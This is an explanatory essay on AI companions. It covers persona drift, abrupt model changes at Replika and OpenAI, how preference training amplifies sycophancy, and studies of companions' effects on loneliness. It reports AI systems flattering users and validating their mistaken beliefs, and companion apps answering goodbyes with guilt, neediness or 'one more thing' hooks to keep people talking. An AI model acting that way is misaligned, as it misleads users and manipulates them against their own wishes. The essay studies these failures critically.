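Developers give a companion its character partly through instructions, which the software inserts at the start of the context window. The instructions might describe a retired sailor who is patient, teases gently and never uses exclamation marks. Training sets the model's underlying habits, such as reply length and how readily it gives advice, so two models with the same instructions can play recognisably different sailors.

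The instructions lose influence as a conversation grows. A 500-word description of the sailor makes up only 2.4% of the text once the sailor and the user have exchanged 20,000 words. The model predicts its next reply from all of that text, including its own earlier replies. If it answers like a customer service agent once, that answer becomes evidence that the sailor talks that way.

Li and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had pairs of chatbots talk to each other and checked whether they kept following their instructions. The chatbots drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. The researchers attributed this partly to the models paying less attention to the instructions as the conversation grew longer. The study used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and newer models probably follow their instructions for longer.

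The subject of a conversation, as well as its length, can affect how steadily a model keeps its character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a pattern in the internal activity of several open models that tracks how closely each keeps to its usual role as a helpful assistant. The models tended to drift from that role when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked about the models' own nature, both of which are common in conversations with a companion.

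Lu and colleagues steadied the models by limiting how far this activity strayed. The method may suit an assistant better than a sailor character, who is meant to sound different from an assistant. Developers can also repeat the character description near the latest message, or have a second model check each reply before the user hears it. The check adds delay, which is a serious drawback in speech.

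A character can be steady without behaving the same way every time. A patient friend may listen on Monday and give advice on Thursday. The repetition that Zhan and colleagues measured would make a character predictable without making it convincing.

### Characters that changed overnight

Drift happens within individual conversations, but a company can change every user's companion at once by replacing the model, its instructions or the filters on its replies. In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Around the same time, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika for users everywhere. People who had treated their Replikas as partners now got cold replies or a change of subject.

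Luka had not deleted these users' accounts, yet many said that their companion was gone. De Freitas and colleagues (2024) found in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that users who thought their companion's identity had changed were more likely to mourn it and to value the new version less. In March Luka restored the earlier behaviour for people who had joined before February. The episode suggests that a companion can remember a user's life and still lose its identity if it responds to her differently.

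OpenAI caused a similar reaction with a general assistant. When it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Some users said they had lost a friend, and others complained that GPT-5 was colder. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that share amounts to hundreds of thousands of people.

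Some of what users missed may have been GPT-4o's tendency to flatter them (*sycophancy*), so keeping a character unchanged isn't always in a user's interest. Luka and OpenAI could both argue that they were correcting something harmful. But a company can correct one habit without changing everything else at the same time, and it can tell users in advance what will change.

A company can copy a companion's instructions and notes to a new model, but not the habits stored in the old model's weights. To measure the change, it could run the same conversations through both models and ask long-standing users which replies came from their companion. If they were right about half the time, they would be guessing, and the character would have survived in those conversations. At 90%, the company would know before release that many users would notice the loss. Keeping the old model available avoids the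 loss, but uses computing power and preserves the old model's faults.

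## Training for approval, and what companions do for their users

Some of the people who mourned GPT-4o were missing a model that flattered them. Training a model on what people like can easily produce flattery. A companion may also please its user without making her less lonely, so researchers have to study its effect on loneliness separately from whether users like it.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

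Developers call the network that learns from raters' choices the *reward model*. It gives each answer a score, r, and they usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) − r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is called the Bradley–Terry model. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. Rearranging the formula shows that the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A.

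Suppose a user writes, "My brother forgot my birthday, so he obviously doesn't care about me." Answer A agrees with her, while answer B sympathises but points out that her brother drove her to hospital last month. If raters prefer A 60% of the time, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the gap between the two answers' scores is ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

The developers then train the main model to earn high scores. If they did nothing else, it would learn to give answer A every time. They therefore add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, π₀, and look for the model π that maximises

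E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E[r] is the average score, KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With two answers, this gives a simple rule:

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

If the original model was equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, the new odds are e^4.05, or about 58 to 1. The trained model agrees with the user 98% of the time, although four raters in ten preferred the other answer. A larger penalty keeps the model closer to the raters' actual split:

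| β | Odds of the agreeable answer | How often the model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the general case and shows that the result also depends on how the original model behaved. (Its β is the inverse of the one used here.) If the original model agreed with a false belief only once in 1,000 replies, the training in the last row of the table would raise that to about 5%. It is therefore hard to train a model to flatter users when it is confident of the facts. This protection is weaker for personal questions, such as whether a user's brother cares about her, because the model can seldom be confident of the answer.

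The calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers, that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly, and that training finds the best solution, none of which is quite true in practice. With more than two answers, whether the model becomes more or less agreeable can depend on how hard the developers train it. Suppose the original model can agree with the user in ten equally likely ways. Nine of them score 0.405 more than a correction, but the tenth encourages her to do something dangerous, and raters prefer it to a correction only 1% of the time, which is a gap of about −4.6. The average gap is then slightly negative, so light training would make the model a little less agreeable, but heavy training would make it more agreeable because it would drop the dangerous answer and favour the other nine.

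Raters may prefer agreement because it sounds supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect the bias is worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply. They haven't tested this, but it would be a serious problem for companions, whose users are often the only people who see the conversation. The woman in the example already believes her brother doesn't care, so she is more likely than a stranger to give answer A a thumbs-up.

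### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this seems to have happened to ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, and users soon shared examples of the model praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI said it had combined several changes that each looked useful alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that the model's memory of a user could sometimes make sycophancy worse, which is a problem for companions because they need a good memory.

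The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update. OpenAI's account fits the theory well, but the company made several changes at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.

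### Measuring and reducing sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure." For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions.

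They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the selected one more sycophantic on questions where agreement scored higher, and more truthful on the rest. Preference training can therefore reduce flattery when raters reward correction, as they apparently did for most of these questions. But these questions had known answers, unlike a request for advice about a brother.

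Cheng and colleagues' study of personal advice, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, flattering advice made participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But participants rated this advice as better and were more willing to use the model again. A model trained on those ratings would learn to give the more harmful advice.

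Companies have made some progress. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. These figures come from the company's own tests and can't be compared directly with Cheng's, because OpenAI and Cheng define flattery differently.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from an answer's score when the answer agrees with a false belief. In the birthday example, a penalty of 0.405 would cancel the raters' bias and leave the original odds unchanged. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the result of training as little as possible. They didn't train a model this way, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a score for agreement reduced sycophancy.

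To apply the penalty, developers need software that can recognise agreement, which is hard when a reply agrees only by what it leaves out. They also need to know when the user is wrong, because if they penalised all agreement, the companion would argue with a woman who had correctly concluded that her brother was treating her badly.

Developers can also replace some human ratings with written rules or another AI's judgements. This avoids the raters' bias towards agreeableness, but developers then have to decide when a companion should contradict its user, and an AI judge may have learned the same bias from people.

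### Messages that delay a goodbye

A companion can also serve its maker's interests over the user's by keeping her in a conversation she wants to end. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what companion apps do when users say goodbye. In three sets of records, between 11% and 23% of conversations included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one. A company can therefore often tell when a user is about to leave.

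The researchers then tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and said goodbye. The researchers checked the companion's next reply for emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss or ignoring the goodbye. They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% for these five apps. They found none in replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which is designed to support well-being.

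These results show that the tactics are common, but not that the companies planned them. Users create many of the characters on some of these apps, and language models are trained on a lot of fiction in which lovers beg each other to stay. Some replies were plainly role-play, with the character grabbing the user's arm. Still, Flourish's result shows that a company can avoid such replies.

To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies, chosen at random, and could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

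| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Says it has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

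Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, while the other messages worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed longer. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the participant said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, including one who offered to come back after eight in the evening. Each of these attempts to leave would improve a score like XiaoIce's, which counts turns.

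In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and criticise it to others. This gives a company that wants to keep its customers some reason to avoid such farewells. But needy and coercive messages damaged the app's reputation most, while the message that held people longest relied on curiosity. A company could therefore drop the needy and coercive messages and keep those that appeal to curiosity.

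### Relief after a conversation

De Freitas and his colleagues have also found evidence that companions help lonely people. In one experiment from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. They rated their loneliness on a short standard questionnaire. Talking to the chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube.

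The other person was a stranger the researchers had recruited online, so the result does not show that a chatbot is as good as a friend. But it does show that the relief comes from more than passing the time, since watching YouTube also passed the time and did not bring the same relief.

In another study, people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that the loneliest people benefited most, but the relief did not carry over to the next day. Someone whose loneliness was 6 out of 10 might drop to 5 every evening and be back at 6 every morning.

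### Trials that lasted for weeks

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues tested whether daily conversations have a lasting effect. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), they randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted another new student they didn't know, some chatted with an AI designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the drop at around 9%. Chatting with the AI reduced loneliness no more than writing the journal entry did.

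This is good evidence about cause because the tasks were assigned at random. It also fits De Freitas's results, since a chatbot may offer about as much comfort as a stranger over 15 minutes, while a fellow student can become a friend over two weeks. But both students were new to the university and could meet for coffee, an advantage that human partners wouldn't have everywhere. A housebound woman of 80 may have no such partner, so in her case it might be fairer to compare the chatbot with an evening of television.

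*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports another trial, which assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion or to play word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. People who wanted more social contact tended to see the companion as more human, and people who saw it as more human reported a greater effect on their dealings with others. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This counts against the idea that every companion is addictive, though the trial didn't test one that begged its users to stay.

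Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI ran the largest of these trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

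In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that voice had small benefits over text and that personal conversations left people slightly lonelier. In a later version, they reported no significant effects of voice or topic. The early differences probably depended on how the researchers analysed the data, so developers shouldn't design a product around them.

Both versions report that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. The researchers accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but they didn't assign how long each person talked, so something else could explain the pattern. For example, a man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, even if ChatGPT has no effect on his loneliness.

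Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Participants used it for only about five minutes a day on average, and most had never used a companion app. This makes the trial weak evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

### Long-term users

Heavy users are easier to study by survey, though surveys are poor at separating cause from effect. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Of these, 237 also shared their chats, which contained 464,687 messages. Only 11.8% said companionship was their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner".

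People who used the app mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users. The difference was larger among those who used it intensively or told it more about themselves. People with few close friends and relatives were more likely to want companionship from it, but Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that it made up for their small social circles. But overall, heavier users reported higher well-being.

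Stanford HAI's headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), is a stronger claim than a single survey can support. People may seek companionship from a chatbot because they are already unhappy. People also tend to share more when something is wrong, so unhappiness might be linked to self-disclosure even if confiding in a chatbot helped.

Following the same people over time can help establish which came first. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang et al., 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using the app. Among 331 who still used chatbots, the number who described a companion-like relationship rose from 173 to 217.

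People who used the app more at the start tended to use it more a year later, and heavier use at that point went with lower well-being. Time spent with other people explained much of this link. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average (more than about 84% of users) spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. Each standard deviation of time with others went with a well-being score about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives a drop in well-being of roughly 0.02 standard deviations through less time with others, equivalent to about a third of a point on an IQ test, where a standard deviation is 15 points.

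An effect that small could matter across millions of users, but few of them would notice it. Cause and effect may also be reversed. The same follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being, so people may have turned to the app because they had lost touch with friends. Nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't answer that survey, so those who did may not be typical.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but not the reverse. They urge caution because the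 analysis was exploratory. The safest conclusion is that loneliness may lead people to chatbots, while the evidence that chatbots then make them lonelier is weaker.

Aalto University researchers compared Replika users' Reddit posts with those of similar people. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that Replika users wrote more about relationships but also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. HIIT describes the study as causal because the researchers used statistical methods to make the groups comparable. Yet many of the 18 users they interviewed had turned to a companion after a bereavement or breakup, or when they were lonely. If the comparison group had not been through similar losses, those losses could explain the difference.

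The most favourable recent findings come from Durham University Business School and its partners. In one set of interviews and four quantitative studies with 1,447 people in Britain and the United States, users who found their companion attentive and non-judgemental felt a greater sense of belonging, had higher self-esteem and were less lonely. The university's announcement, *AI companions reduce loneliness by fostering a sense of belonging and self-esteem*, presents this as cause and effect, but the findings it describes are associations. People with high self-esteem may find it easier to feel accepted by a chatbot or anyone else.

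The psychologist Nicholas Epley doubts that a chatbot can provide this kind of connection. He told Fortune (2026) that people don't feel known by somebody after talking to one. He and Durham could both be right, since a person can feel accepted for an evening without feeling known.

### Attachment and rare outcomes

Some users also feel responsible for their companion. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who wondered what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to it. He knew it was a program, but he felt negligent for creating something that seemed to depend on him. Other users have reported guilt about deleting a companion or leaving it idle. A companion adds to this guilt when it answers a goodbye by saying it needs the user.

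Human relationships can end when people move away or die, but a software companion can last as long as a company keeps running it. Knox and colleagues suggest giving companions a happy way to leave. Some Tamagotchis in the early 2000s found a mate and moved out if their owners raised them well. Similarly, a companion that a widow had used for a year might say it was glad to see her so busy and suggest talking less often. It is not yet known whether this would comfort her or feel like another loss.

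Average results can also hide rare but important cases. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, Maples and colleagues found that 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. But families have blamed several suicides on intense relationships with chatbots. Neither the survey nor the families' accounts prove that a chatbot caused these outcomes.

A trial of ordinary size would probably miss such cases. If a companion seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial of 100 users would include no one harmed that way about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰). Lawmakers have therefore not waited for trials. Since January 2026, California has required companion services to have a procedure for responding to suicidal remarks and to remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours.

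### Why benefit over months is hard to train for

People approve of flattery and can be kept talking against their wishes, so a developer might prefer to reward a companion for improving its users' lives. But that reward would come too late and too rarely to show which replies helped. A companion that sends a user 20 replies a day will have sent about 3,600 in six months. If her loneliness score then falls by one point, the developer doesn't know whether the cause was a remark in March, the general tone of the replies or a new neighbour. A rater comparing two answers, by contrast, judges specific replies within a minute.

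Averaging over many users would help, but detecting small effects requires very large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions of a companion, a company would need about 390 users per version. For a difference of 0.02, the size of the link that Zhang and colleagues found through time with other people, it would need about 39,000. The company might also replace both versions before the results came in.

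The company would also have to count people who leave. Some may stop using a companion because it helped and they now have friends to see, and others because it upset them. If the company surveyed only current users, a version that drove away its unhappiest users would appear to make people happier.

Training directly on users' reports of their well-being would create a new kind of sycophancy. The companion could raise its score by persuading a user that she was less lonely, or by being more charming on the day of the survey. A count of evenings out with friends would be harder to fake, but a companion trained on it might nag an exhausted user to go to a party.

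Even an honest report may not settle what counts as a benefit. Knox and colleagues give the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette now but also wants to quit. Similarly, a user may want to talk until two in the morning but also want to be someone who goes to bed at eleven. Developers could ask her, when she is rested, how she would like the companion to respond late at night. The companion could then use her answer as well as her approval in the moment, though she might change her mind for good reasons.

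Long-term evidence is more practical for testing finished versions than for rewarding individual replies. A company could train two versions by ordinary methods, one of them with rules against flattery and manipulative farewells, and randomly assign tens of thousands of consenting users to each. After six months, outside researchers could ask everyone in both groups, including those who had stopped using the app, about their loneliness and friendships. If users of the stricter version talked to it less but had more friends, the company would have to decide whether to accept the loss of income.
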